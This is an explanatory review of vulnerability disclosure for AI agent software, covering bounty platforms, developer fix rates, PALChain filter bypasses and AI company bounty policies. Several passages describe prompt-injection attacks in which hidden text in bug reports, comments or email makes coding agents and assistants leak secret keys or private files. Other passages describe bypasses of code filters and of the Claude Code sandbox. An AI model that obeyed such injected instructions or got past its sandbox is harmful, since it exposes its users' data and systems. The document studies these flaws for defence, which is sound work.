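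In the earlier study, Ayala and colleagues found 47 CVE numbers with no NVD entry across bounty reports and GitHub advisories, and asked MITRE about them. MITRE attributed most of the gaps to issuers that had reserved a number but not published its record. For many bounty reports, the issuer was the bounty platform. The researchers' email led MITRE to add 12 of the missing entries, which suggests that nobody had been checking.

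One of the missing numbers belonged to a critical flaw in dompdf, a program that converts web pages to PDF files. The report became public in October 2021, but two years later the official CVE entry still listed the number only as reserved. GitHub took most of its advisories from the NVD at the time and had none for this flaw, so it sent no alerts. Of 100 popular projects that used dompdf, 61 still allowed a vulnerable version.

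For a reporter, a reserved CVE number may be worth almost as much as a published one, because it appears on the huntr report and can go on a CV. Users benefit only when the record reaches the databases their tools check. The payment rules rewarded reporters for getting a number reserved, but left it to huntr's staff to get the record into those databases.

Maintainers also influenced whether a flaw got a CVE number. At the time of the general study, huntr needed a maintainer's permission to assign one unless the project was among the most popular 40% of packages or repositories. Under its later guidelines, huntr would generally respect a maintainer's wishes but could overrule them if a flaw put many users at serious risk. Ayala and colleagues read 250 bounty reports that had no CVE, and in 70% of them the maintainer had given no reason for not requesting one.

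Some maintainers had reasons to avoid the extra attention that a CVE number brings. Reports with CVE numbers took longer to resolve than those without, and 46 of 49 maintainers who answered a follow-up question said this matched their experience. Nineteen said such flaws were more complex or severe, 17 mentioned the formal process, and 16 mentioned public scrutiny or a lack of resources. Easily demonstrated flaws met less resistance. When a report with a CVE number relied mainly on a video or screenshots, 55% of maintainers made no comment or just thanked the reporter. Flaws visible on screen, such as a script running in a web page, therefore suited the system better than flaws that need a complicated setup.

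### What maintainers thought of bounty reports

For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) first asked 51 maintainers who had confirmed flaws through huntr to list the benefits and burdens of reviewing bounty reports. They then asked 90 maintainers, including some from projects that used other programmes, to rate the importance of the resulting 40 items. Finally, they interviewed 17 people from the first survey. Most participants had no security background, and more than half worked on projects without sponsorship or public funding.

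The researchers turned the ratings into weights that add up to 1 within each category. If two items have weights *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that a maintainer ranks the first above the second is:

a / (a + b)

| Item | Listed by (of 51) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | | |
| Private disclosure | 4 | 0.155 |
| More people examining the project | 13 | 0.142 |
| Detailed reports | 8 | 0.138 |
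| Better overall security | 33 | 0.124 |
| **Burdens** | | |
| Reporters focused on money or CVE numbers | 12 | 0.141 |
| Pressure to review quickly | 12 | 0.113 |
| Difficulty testing fixes | 5 | 0.112 |
| Overstated severity | 9 | 0.096 |
| Low-quality reports or spam | 22 | 0.094 |

Private disclosure ranked first among the benefits, although only four people had listed it. People listed low-quality reports more often than any other burden, but these reports ranked fifth in importance. The differences in importance are modest, however. By the formula, a maintainer would rank reporters' focus on money or CVE numbers above low-quality reports about 60% of the time. Ten of the 17 interviewees thought this focus caused the low-quality reports, so the ranking may partly reflect whether people blamed the motive or the result.

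Of the features platforms already offered, maintainers rated points for valid reports as the most helpful. They also wanted better ways to measure a reporter's reputation and to call in security experts. Help creating CVE numbers ranked second to last among the existing features, though seven interviewees considered it essential. One interviewee called CVE numbers a "very weird incentive" and cared only about solving the problem. Points may have been popular because reporters earned them only for valid reports, whereas bounties and CVE numbers also encouraged people to exaggerate.

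Eleven interviewees had received reports that overstated a flaw's severity. One said reporters would choose the maximum for every question in the severity score to see whether it would be accepted. Several described reported attacks that required the attacker to be an administrator already. A higher severity could bring a larger bounty, so reporters had a reason to start high and let the maintainer argue it down. This added work to reports that were otherwise valid.

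Maintainers felt pressure to respond quickly partly because reporters might publish the flaw, and some felt it long before any deadline had passed. Fourteen of the 17 maintainers described no bad experiences with disclosure, but three had seen a reporter publish too early. In one case, the reporter published instructions for exploiting a flaw on the day of the patch, just before the Christmas holidays. Another maintainer worried that a reporter who got no immediate reply might publish the flaw or exploit it.

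These results probably understate the burdens on AI projects. The researchers recruited people who had confirmed at least one real flaw, so anyone who had received only bad reports, or had given up on the platform, was unlikely to take part. Most participants had used huntr when it covered open-source software in general. The surveys ran from January to May 2024, when AI tools were less able to write convincing reports.

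Duplicates ranked near the bottom of the list of burdens, but the interviews suggest that they also put careful reporters at a disadvantage, which the ranking doesn't show. One maintainer saw four or five people report the same bug at about the same time. Another had to mark a report as a duplicate even though it was much clearer than the first and included code and screenshots. Only the first valid report earned the bounty, so a reporter who took the time to write a better explanation risked losing the payment to someone who submitted sooner.

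## How agent developers answered early reports, 2023 to 2025

The huntr figures mix maintainers' response times with the platform's publication schedule. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined developers' responses to reported flaws more directly in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*. They collected 221 flaws in 50 agent applications and recorded how the developers reacted, what kind of fix they made, how long it took and whether an attacker could still exploit the flaw afterwards.

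To choose the applications, the researchers searched GitHub for "llm agent" and took the 100 projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. They added projects from two curated lists, then removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars and anything that wasn't an agent application. Of the 123 projects left, they studied the 50 with the most stars. They looked for flaws in the CVE database, the projects' security advisories and GitHub issues, the public threads where people report bugs. They included issues because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing it in any database.

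The sample includes only popular projects and public reports. Popular projects usually have more people to deal with reports, so the results probably overstate how responsive agent developers are overall. The researchers would also have missed any private report that a developer ignored and the reporter never published.

### What developers did about 221 flaws

Shen and colleagues sorted the developers' reactions into four classes. "Mitigated" covers any step meant to reduce the risk, including a warning to users.

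| Developer's reaction | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored or disputed the report | 52 | 23.5% |
| Acknowledged a risk but took no action | 10 | 4.5% |
| Mitigated the flaw after more than 60 days | 26 | 11.8% |
| Mitigated the flaw within 60 days | 133 | 60.2% |

Developers mitigated 159 of the 221 flaws, taking a median of 11 days and a mean of 30.3. A quarter of these mitigations took two days or less, and the slowest took 209. If the other 62 flaws are counted as still unmitigated, the median for all 221 is between 11 and 50 days.

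The researchers call the 52 cases in the top row "no response", but these include developers who replied that the report was wrong. The flaw stays in place either way. Better contact details might help with developers who never open a report, but those who reply that the behaviour is intended already know about it and disagree that it is a flaw. The researchers don't report how many of the 52 cases were of each kind, so 23.5% is an upper limit on the share of reports that developers ignored.

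The researchers chose the 60-day cutoff based on their experience. They describe the faster mitigations as "high-priority", but speed is only a rough guide to priority. A developer may fix a minor flaw the day it is reported because it needs one line of code, and spend three months on a serious one that requires a redesign.

### A quick response can leave the flaw open

Of the 159 attempted mitigations, 104 stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw, 12 worked only if users configured the software properly, and 43 left the flaw exploitable. Shen and colleagues count the first two groups as effective, which gives 116 successes, or 73%. The success rate is 65% if only the first group counts.

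Developers most often responded by adding a filter, which they did for 93 flaws. A filter checks input or generated code and rejects anything that looks dangerous, and a developer can often add one without changing much else. Developers replaced the risky code with a safer design for 34 flaws, issued a warning for 25, removed the feature for 13 and moved the code into a package labelled experimental for 12. They isolated the risky code from the rest of the system for only two. For some flaws, they used more than one remedy.

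A developer can write a warning in minutes, but a warning doesn't stop an attack. In 17 of the 43 failures, the developer had only warned users or moved the code. In another 24, the developer had added a filter that attackers could get around. The timing figures count all of these as mitigations, so a short response time doesn't always mean that the developer repaired the flaw.

The failures were concentrated in one type of flaw. In 52 of the 221 cases, the software passed a model's output to a tool without adequate checks. Developers tried and failed to mitigate 24 of these, or 46%, compared with 19 of the other 169 flaws, or 11%. For many ordinary flaws, the developer can define a safe input, such as a file path inside a particular folder. When a tool runs code written by a model, useful and harmful outputs are both programs, and it's much harder to write a rule that separates them.

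*Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger study than Shen and colleagues', examined 529 flaws in 75 projects, from model-training tools to chat applications. Fixes were available for 300 of the flaws, and 8% of those fixes were ineffective, compared with 27% of the mitigations in Shen and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. Leaving out the 17 cases where developers only warned users or moved code lowers Shen and colleagues' failure rate to 18%. The larger study also covered more kinds of software, and about a quarter of its flaws were path traversal, which has well-known fixes.

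### PALChain and its filters

PALChain is a component of LangChain that answers questions, such as maths problems, by having a model write a short Python program and then running it. An attacker who can influence the question can get the model to write a malicious program, such as one that runs system commands on the server.

A flaw in LangChain's PALChain component became public on 3 July 2023. LangChain was already planning to split its software into several packages, and on 22 July it released a separate one for experimental code. It moved PALChain there, along with other components that had CVE numbers, and gave users a week to migrate before it removed these components from the core package. The developers wanted a smaller core package with no known flaws, and a place where contributors could try out ideas without anyone mistaking them for finished products. They told users that the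 move had not changed how the components worked.

LangChain (2023) titled its announcement "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental". OSV's *PYSEC-2023-98* (2023), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists the fix as version 0.0.247 of the core package, which removed PALChain. This made the core package safer for people who used LangChain for other purposes, but PALChain users had to install the new package, which still contained the flaw.

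By September, PALChain had a filter that inspected the generated program before running it. By default, it was meant to block module imports and calls to four named functions. On 1 September, researchers at Palo Alto Networks told LangChain that a different built-in function could still load the forbidden modules. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day and later added more functions to the filter. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), published on 9 October, describes the flaw as a bypass of the first fix.

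The response came within a day, but response time doesn't measure whether a flaw was fixed. The warning left the flaw exploitable, and the wider filter lasted only until early 2024. Python programs can reach a forbidden function indirectly, through the internal attributes of harmless objects. LangChain responded by blocking a list of these attributes, eight of which appear in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026). While working on this fix, a LangChain developer retitled the proposed code change because he didn't think the team could claim it solved the problem. He wrote that approaches that filter out dangerous code were "impossible to guarantee".

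In June 2024, the component received another CVE number. The package still gave access to Python without asking users to opt in, which NVD's *CVE-2024-38459* attributes to the incomplete previous fix. That month, huntr listed a report of another PALChain bypass as a duplicate, which suggests someone else had already found it.

LangChain moved PALChain to its experimental package more than a month before Palo Alto Networks reported the first bypass of its filters, although Shen and colleagues present the move as a compromise reached after the filters had failed. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in software packages, also puts the move before the failed fixes. The experimental label was therefore a decision about where to keep risky code, and LangChain was still trying to repair PALChain almost a year later.

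If a developer lists the forbidden operations, overlooking a single route leaves the software open to attack. Listing the permitted operations is safer, because an omission only blocks some useful programs. Shen and colleagues argue that strict permission lists conflict with the open-ended purpose of agents. Their argument is persuasive for a coding agent but less so for PALChain, because many maths problems need only numbers, variables and basic arithmetic. LangChain could have offered a restricted calculator by default and required users to switch on full Python.

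Another LangChain flaw was much easier to repair. In October 2023, Palo Alto Networks reported that a component for loading websites would follow links into private networks. LangChain added a user-controlled list of permitted domains. Users can usually say which websites an agent should read, but few could list in advance every program it should be allowed to run.

### When running code is the product

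Developers who left flaws in place often argued that the reported behaviour was an unavoidable part of the feature. Most of the 10 flaws that developers acknowledged but didn't mitigate involved a model's output reaching a tool. In three cases from 2024, the developers publicly explained their reasoning.

Langflow lets users build agents by connecting components on a screen, one of which runs Python code. When someone reported this as a code-execution flaw, a Langflow developer replied that no security update to the component was worthwhile. He wrote that even an isolated environment wouldn't be enough, because "there are too many ways to escape it". He thought administrators should know the risk and prevent clients from running code.

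Imperfect isolation can still stop many attacks and limit the damage from others. Administrators also depend on the developer for safe default settings and for a way to let people use an agent without letting them write its code. The developer could answer that weak isolation would give administrators false confidence and encourage them to open their servers to strangers, but some will open them without it. Attackers later exploited other code-execution flaws in Langflow.

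The public record of the disputed flaw could also mislead users. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-42835* (2024), MITRE reserved a number on 5 August 2024 and published the record on 31 October, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. GitHub's *GHSA-56m6-4mhw-h3g5* (2024), reviewed the next day, lists 1.0.12 as the last affected version. Shen and colleagues cite the case as an example of a flaw that the developers chose not to address. If the component still worked the same way in the next version, users who upgraded would have stopped receiving alerts without becoming any safer.

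LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to private data, can turn a plain-English question into a database query and run it. NVD's *CVE-2024-23751* describes how someone could use a question to make the model delete a table. A LlamaIndex developer replied that text-to-query features would always have exploits, and that people building applications with LlamaIndex had to understand the risks. The project's security policy generally excluded database-query flaws from bounties and CVE numbers.

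The application builder knows things LlamaIndex doesn't, such as whether strangers can ask questions and whether the database account can delete anything. A read-only account would prevent the deletion, and LlamaIndex can't create one for the builder. But if builders are responsible for security, they need to know exactly which components and versions are dangerous, and a CVE record is a standard way to tell them. LlamaIndex could also make its components block queries that change data unless the builder explicitly allows them.

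The exclusion is also too broad. Another LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2024-11958, arose because a search component pasted the user's text directly into a database query. An attacker could use it to take control of the server without tricking a model. Programmers have known how to prevent this mistake for decades, so a rule written for an unavoidable risk shouldn't excuse it. The exclusion applied only "generally," so the project could make exceptions, and this flaw did receive a CVE number.

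LlamaIndex treated experimental code similarly. When the security company HiddenLayer (2024) reported a flaw in a component that runs generated code, the project replied on 6 June 2024 that its policy exempted experimental code from CVE numbers. It added that the risk was already known and that the documentation was full of warnings. HiddenLayer published the flaw 85 days later. Documentation warnings help someone choosing a component, but a user who installed it a year earlier, or received it as part of another program, is more likely to see an automatic alert.

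**MetaGPT** assigns software-development roles to several agents, including one that tests the code the others write. Its developers called a report about this testing step reasonable "in a certain sense", but said there was "always a tradeoff between security and functionality". MetaGPT has to run the programs it writes, and some legitimate programs delete files.

MetaGPT doesn't have to give the programs it tests access to everything on the user's computer. It could run each program in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and delete the container afterwards. Shen and colleagues note that containers are hard to provide for millions of simultaneous users and don't suit agents that must make lasting changes to a system. A test run usually has neither problem, so of the three projects, MetaGPT had the weakest reason to leave its feature unprotected. Its developers would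 still have to decide whether the container could use the internet, which some programs need and some attacks would exploit.

### Why the dispute slows triage

Maintainers ordinarily triage a report by following the reporter's steps to see whether the attack works. When the report concerns a tool that runs code, both sides may agree that the code ran but disagree about whether that was a flaw. A better demonstration won't settle this, because they disagree about who was supposed to be able to run code.

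If an agent has a tool that runs Python, its maintainer can't classify a report about that tool without knowing how people use the software. If a user asks the agent to run a program on their own laptop, the tool is working as intended. If a company puts the agent on a public website, a stranger who types a request can run code on the company's server. If the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, the page's author can run code on the user's laptop. The maintainer of a framework often doesn't know how people use it, and a reporter who tested only the framework may not know either.

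While the maintainer and the reporter disagree about who the attacker is, the maintainer can't assign a meaningful severity and has little reason to prepare a fix for something they consider a feature. Meanwhile, someone else may publish a CVE record for the unfixed flaw. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how many days these disagreements add, so the evidence that they slow triage comes from individual cases.

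Public databases disagreed about whether MetaGPT's developers had fixed the flaw. GitHub's *Code execution in metagpt* (2024) lists no patched version and treats releases up to 0.6.6 as vulnerable, while GCVE's *PYSEC-2024-9* (2024) gives version 0.6.5 as the fix. Both describe the flaw as special characters reaching a system command, which a developer could repair without stopping MetaGPT from running code. But that repair wouldn't protect users from an attacker who could influence the generated program, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it fixed the problem.

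A written policy can make triage much faster. LlamaIndex could refer HiddenLayer to an existing rule instead of arguing the point, and AI companies use their bounty scope rules in much the same way. The policy also saves reporters from spending days on something the project will reject. But closing a report does not fix the flaw, and the project has less reason to look closely at a report that seems to fall under an exclusion.

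The labels on closed reports don't show whether this has happened. huntr's page for LlamaIndex lists a run of code-execution reports from October 2025, several from the same person, marked "not applicable". The page gives no reasons, so the reports may have been wrong, or they may have described real behaviour that the project considered the user's responsibility.

Ponte (2026) writes in *Infrastructure Compromise* that LlamaIndex called his report about file access and code execution "Not Applicable", then changed the affected code over the next two releases without requesting a CVE number. This is his account alone, and developers often change code for other reasons. If he is right, users of older versions received no alert, and he got no credit for a report that led to a fix.

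Some developers did not respond to reports at all. According to GitLab's records of later MetaGPT flaws, in versions up to 0.8.2, the project was told early through a public issue and had not responded. Because the reports were public, attackers had time to exploit the flaws while the project stayed silent.

### Exposure windows of 41 and 398.5 days

In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu measured how long vulnerable versions had been available before developers released a fixed one. They collected 50 GitHub security advisories published up to June 2025, 21 for applications built on language models and 29 for inference frameworks, which are programs that run models on a user's own hardware. The frameworks aren't agent software, but many agents depend on them.

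| | Applications | Inference frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Median exposure window | 41 days | 398.5 days |
| Mean exposure window | 234 days | 504 days |
| Longest exposure window | 819 days | 2,340 days |
| Flaws dated from the project's first release | 5 of 17 | 14 of 29 |

The bottom row explains much of the uncertainty. Advisories often say only that a flaw affects every version before the fixed one. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues assumed that the flaw had existed since the project's first public release unless they found a narrower range. They call this assumption conservative, and it does avoid understating how long users may have been at risk. But it can only lengthen the estimated window, so it is a poor basis for saying one group of developers was slower than another.

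Suppose a project first appeared on 1 January 2023, added a faulty feature on 1 November 2024 and fixed it on 1 December. Users were exposed for 30 days. If the advisory lists "all versions before 1.5" as affected, the method counts from 1 January 2023 and gives 700 days. The error grows with the age of the project, even if its developers respond as quickly as everyone else.

The 2,340-day maximum is consistent with a calculation that assumes the flaw existed from the project's first day. The figure must belong to Amazon's SageMaker Python toolkit, which dates from December 2017, because the other two frameworks, llama.cpp and vLLM, first appeared in 2023. Counting 2,340 days from the toolkit's first release leads to the spring of 2024. The flaw may have been there from the beginning, but the figure alone doesn't establish that.

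About half of the framework windows rest on this assumption, compared with fewer than a third of the application windows. The median for frameworks could therefore be much too high, but the study doesn't give enough information to correct it. The researchers also report 29 patched framework flaws and one unpatched, which is mistakenly one more than the number of framework advisories. A median of 398.5 days requires an even number of values, so they probably analysed 28 patched flaws.

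Gomez-Rangel and colleagues attribute the longer windows to the difficulty of repairing low-level code that is closely tied to the rest of the system. This is plausible because many of the framework flaws involved memory-handling errors. But an exposure window also includes the time before anyone reports the flaw, so comparing the 398.5-day median with the 11-day median in Shen and colleagues' study doesn't show that framework developers respond more slowly than agent developers.

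The two studies also drew on different sources, which may help explain why only four of the 50 flaws (8%) in Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' sample were unpatched, while 28% of those in Shen and colleagues' sample had no mitigation. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues used advisories from the projects' own GitHub pages, and a maintainer who ignores or rejects a report has little reason to publish an advisory. Shen and colleagues also searched public issues and the CVE database, where such reports are more likely to appear.

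One of the four unpatched flaws still appeared in an advisory because the vLLM team had explained its decision not to patch it. The team wrote that a patch was unnecessary because an attacker could use the flaw only in an uncommon setup or in an older version of the system that was no longer the default. Users could disagree, but they at least knew which setup to avoid.

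## Which flaws AI companies accept, pay for and publish, 2018 to 2026

AI companies have the same disagreements with people who report flaws as the open-source developers who refused to treat an agent's normal behaviour as a flaw. But most have more money than a volunteer project, and they can settle some of these disagreements in advance by writing down which reports they will accept and pay for.

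Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the rules of 264 companies that build AI products, taken from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying for them. The researchers found only a contact address for 21 companies (8%) and no reporting channel for 96 (36%). Among companies that provide AI models, 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data-science platforms.

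Forty-eight companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The others may still accept them. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Without a stated rule, people who report flaws have to do the work before they find out whether the company will accept their report.

### What the policies cover

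Piao and colleagues counted how often policies accepted or excluded each named issue. The table gives some of the most relevant counts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Model extraction means copying a model or its secrets by querying it.

| Issue named in the policy | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
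| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept flaws that their policies defined by the security harm involved. One attack can fit several categories. For example, a prompt injection may let an attacker read another customer's files, and a reporter who describes it as unauthorised access to data has a better chance of having it accepted than one who describes it as a way to manipulate the model. The counts are small, though, and the 10 policies that accepted prompt injection belong to fewer than 4% of the companies in the study.

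The earliest AI rule the researchers found dates from December 2018, when the travel company Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems. They date the next rule, in which the software company Asana accepted prompt injection, to 2020. That is probably too early, because the term came into use only in 2022. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024.

Only 33 bounty programmes published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for other flaws, nine offered more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious of the other flaws.

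### Rules at five large companies

Large AI companies tend to separate attacks on other people from misuse of one's own session. In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered prompt injections that victims couldn't see and that changed their accounts, but excluded jailbreaks, which Google said affect only the user's own session. Google launched a separate AI bounty that October. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, qualifying flaws include hidden text that makes Google Home unlock a door and hidden text that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the top rewards for flaws in flagship products were $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Bonuses could bring the total to $30,000.

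OpenAI used to send AI issues to an unpaid channel, arguing that model problems were a poor fit for bounties because it couldn't fix them directly. In March 2026, it opened a second bounty programme for safety and abuse risks (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts attacks in which an outsider's text takes over someone else's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

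Anthropic's bounty policy covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to an email address. Staff can find it hard to tell which category an agent flaw belongs to. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes an attack in which injected text made Anthropic's AI model, Claude, upload a user's private files to the attacker's account. Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue, then acknowledged that its bounty covered such flaws.

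Companies pay for some jailbreaks, usually through small programmes with selected testers. In May 2025, Anthropic started an invite-only bounty for attacks on the filters that protect its models (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions. That is more than three times the top reward for hijacking someone's agent. Choosing the testers and setting a single task keep triage manageable, because staff know what a successful report looks like.

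Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in Piao and colleagues' study, mostly to adjust rewards and how it judged reports. It has a separate severity table for AI flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, takes a narrower view of prompt injection than OpenAI or Google. It holds users responsible for malicious text in content they chose to give an AI tool. It also requires a working demonstration, and gives branded merchandise instead of money for minor findings that lead to a code or documentation fix.

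### One flaw under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a bug report that a stranger posted. The report contains a hidden instruction to send the stranger a password from the developer's files, and the agent follows it in six of ten tests.

| | OpenAI's safety bounty | GitHub's bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | An outsider, so the attack can qualify | Content the user chose to open, so usually the user's responsibility |
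| Success in six of ten tests | Above the 50% minimum | No minimum given, but the demonstration must work |
| Likely result | Eligible for payment | No payment, unless the attack bypasses a security control |

The reporter could improve the GitHub case by showing that the agent reads new bug reports automatically, because then no user has chosen to trust the text. Showing that the attack gets past a network firewall would also help. Both would take more work, and OpenAI's rules would not require either.

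GitHub's position is reasonable when someone downloads and runs a stranger's program, because GitHub hosts more than 600 million code repositories and can't guarantee that each one is safe. But someone who asks an agent to summarise a text hasn't agreed to let it follow instructions in that text, and can't review instructions that are hidden. In its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic similarly makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. That review protects people who read each command, but it's little help when an agent runs unattended.

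Reproducibility is another common reason for exclusion, and Piao and colleagues found it in five companies' policies. Triage staff need to see an attack work to confirm the flaw and check the fix. Even so, an attack that usually fails can be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

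1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

OpenAI's minimum would exclude this attack. It could also exclude some attacks that meet the standard, because a small number of tests gives an unreliable estimate of the success rate. If an attack works 60% of the time, staff who try it ten times will see fewer than five successes about one time in six. A better rule might depend on how many attempts an attacker could make and how much each would cost.

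Companies also exclude some flaws because nobody knows how to fix them. Google says fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible, and nobody has a reliable way to make a model ignore every malicious instruction. Developers can still limit what a hijacked agent can do, for example by removing its access to passwords or to tools it doesn't need. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, made this argument after three companies paid him for versions of the same attack.

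### Flaws that companies paid for but didn't publish

Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, attacked agents that work on code stored on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how they placed instructions in titles and comments that the agents read. The agents revealed secret keys or access tokens that an attacker could use to get into other systems. The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, while the attack on GitHub's Copilot required someone to assign it a malicious bug report.

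All three companies confirmed the findings. Google paid $1,337, GitHub paid $500 and Anthropic paid $100, a very low amount for a flaw that Anthropic rated critical, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Public credit could have partly made up for the low payment, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies issued a CVE number or an advisory.

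Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid in November. It added security advice to the product's documentation, which existing users would have had little reason to reread. GitHub first said it knew about the issue and couldn't reproduce the attack, then paid in March 2026. It called the flaw a known architectural limitation. That explains why GitHub had no simple patch, but users still need to know which secrets to keep away from the tool.

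Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had responded by adding protective instructions to its agent's prompt, and that Anthropic had blocked one of its agent's tools. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't tried to get fully past the new restriction. He wanted Anthropic to give the agent only the tools it needed for a security review.

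Guan made a similar complaint about two flaws in the sandbox that restricts Claude Code's internet access. In the first, a setting meant to block all connections allowed all of them. That flaw received a CVE number, but under the name of a software library inside Claude Code that most users wouldn't recognise. The second let an attacker disguise a forbidden web address as a permitted one. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic marked Guan's report of the second flaw as a duplicate and didn't give the flaw a CVE number.

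Anthropic replied that its staff had already found and fixed the second flaw. The corrected library code became public on 27 March 2026, Claude Code received the fix on 31 March, and Guan sent his report on 3 April. The earlier fix is a good reason not to pay him, but it doesn't explain why users received no warning. By Anthropic's dates, users were exposed for 162 days. For the last four of those days, attackers could study the public fix before Claude Code users could install it.

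Companies do publish some agent flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) records another Claude Code sandbox flaw, which received a CVE number and a GitHub advisory in February 2026. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* notes that a prompt injection flaw in GitHub Copilot also received a CVE number in 2025. Both flaws let an attacker change a settings file on the user's computer, which a developer can prevent with an ordinary patch. Companies seem more willing to publish when they can name a fixed version than when the weakness lies in the agent's design.

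Under its November 2025 CVE policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). It also doesn't assign them to jailbreaks or other problems of model behaviour. A reporter could therefore earn a bounty for hijacking an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers, and the flaw might never appear in a public database.

A practical argument for this policy is that users can't install a patch on OpenAI's servers, but they may still need to change a stolen password or check what the agent did before the fix. The argument doesn't apply to the Anthropic and Google tools that Guan attacked, because customers could keep using an old version, and security scanners would have had no CVE record to match against it.

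Anthropic has had more control over these decisions since 28 July 2026, when it became an authorised issuer of CVE numbers (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). GitHub had issued the number for the February sandbox flaw. Anthropic can now publish CVE records faster, but it also normally has the right of first refusal over CVE numbers for its own products.

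### Sending one report to several companies

Guan's attack affected three companies, so he had to deal with three reporting systems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. The number of fields ranged from seven in one OpenAI form to 53 in a MITRE form. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, because this affects how urgently they need to act, but only two systems included that question.

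Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a shared reporting form, FLARE-AI. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs people reporting such material to the proper authorities, because submitting it may be illegal. For other reports, the answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

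FLARE-AI then produces a report that both people and computers can read. If the reporter names an affected model, the system suggests its developer and other relevant organisations as recipients. The reporter can download the report or choose who should receive it, and FLARE-AI sends it through the recipients' software interfaces or official email addresses. It doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a large collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

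The form makes reporting easier but doesn't require anyone to reply. It could even lengthen queues, because a mistaken report sent to ten companies takes up triage time at each of them. Developers tested early versions with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had found. The tests improved the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting and triage to future research.

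The project builds on a 2024 proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee for "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would extend security reporting to other harmful behaviour by AI systems. They defined a flaw as something that allows someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. They also proposed an independent panel to settle disputes. The panel would help when a company considers an attack expected behaviour, since most bounty rules give the company the final decision about its own product.

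People who report flaws may also need legal protection. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others asked companies to protect researchers from account suspensions too, because someone who loses access to a model can't continue testing it.

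A company can't make these promises for anyone else. OpenAI tells reporters that if an agent uses another firm's MCP server during a test, they must follow that firm's terms as well. A reporter could therefore have OpenAI's permission to test its agent and still get into trouble with the firm whose server the agent used.

### What EU law requires companies to report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some reporting compulsory. From 11 September 2026, Article 14 applies to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, and it covers products already on the market. A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first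 two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

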